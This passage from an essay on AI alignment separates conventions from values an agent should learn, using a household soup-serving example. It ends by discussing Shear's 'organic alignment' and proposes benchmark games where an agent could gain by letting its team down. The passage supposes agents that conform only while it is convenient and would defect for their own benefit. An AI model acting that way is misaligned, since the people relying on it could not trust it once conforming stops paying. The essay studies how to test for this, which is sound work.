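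However, that wish depends on which code people use. People who put out the ingredient they want would like the agent to read it that way, but they would want it to follow the opposite code if everyone used that one. Following the code gives them something they want in either case, without showing that the agent knows or cares which soup they like.

Some customs matter to people for their own sake. A family that serves its oldest guest first out of respect wouldn't gladly switch to serving the youngest, even if everyone else did. By Lewis's fifth clause, such a custom isn't purely a convention. It belongs in the family's reward function, along with the wish for hot soup, and an experimenter can vary it like any other preference. Suppose that every household serves the oldest guest first, but only half of them mind whether the agent does. An agent that follows the custom everywhere will please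 both groups as long as the custom doesn't conflict with anything else they want. When following it would let someone's soup go cold, an agent that understands how much each household cares about the custom will keep it only for the households that mind.

An agent that treated every established practice as a value would also lock in practices that suit some people better than others, like the weekly opera that Chris enjoys more than Pat. To respect both people, the agent has to know what each thinks of the arrangement.

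Shear might take the objection further, because in his view alignment means belonging to a group, and an agent that only served one person's wishes would be a tool. But he too distinguishes members who care from those who only conform. He told McKenzie that most people care about those around them and so don't want to be criminals, and that the police are there to catch the exceptions. A caring member and a conformist behave the same way as long as conforming is convenient. To measure organic alignment in his sense, the Alignment League Benchmark would have to include games in which a Cog could do better for itself by letting its team down.
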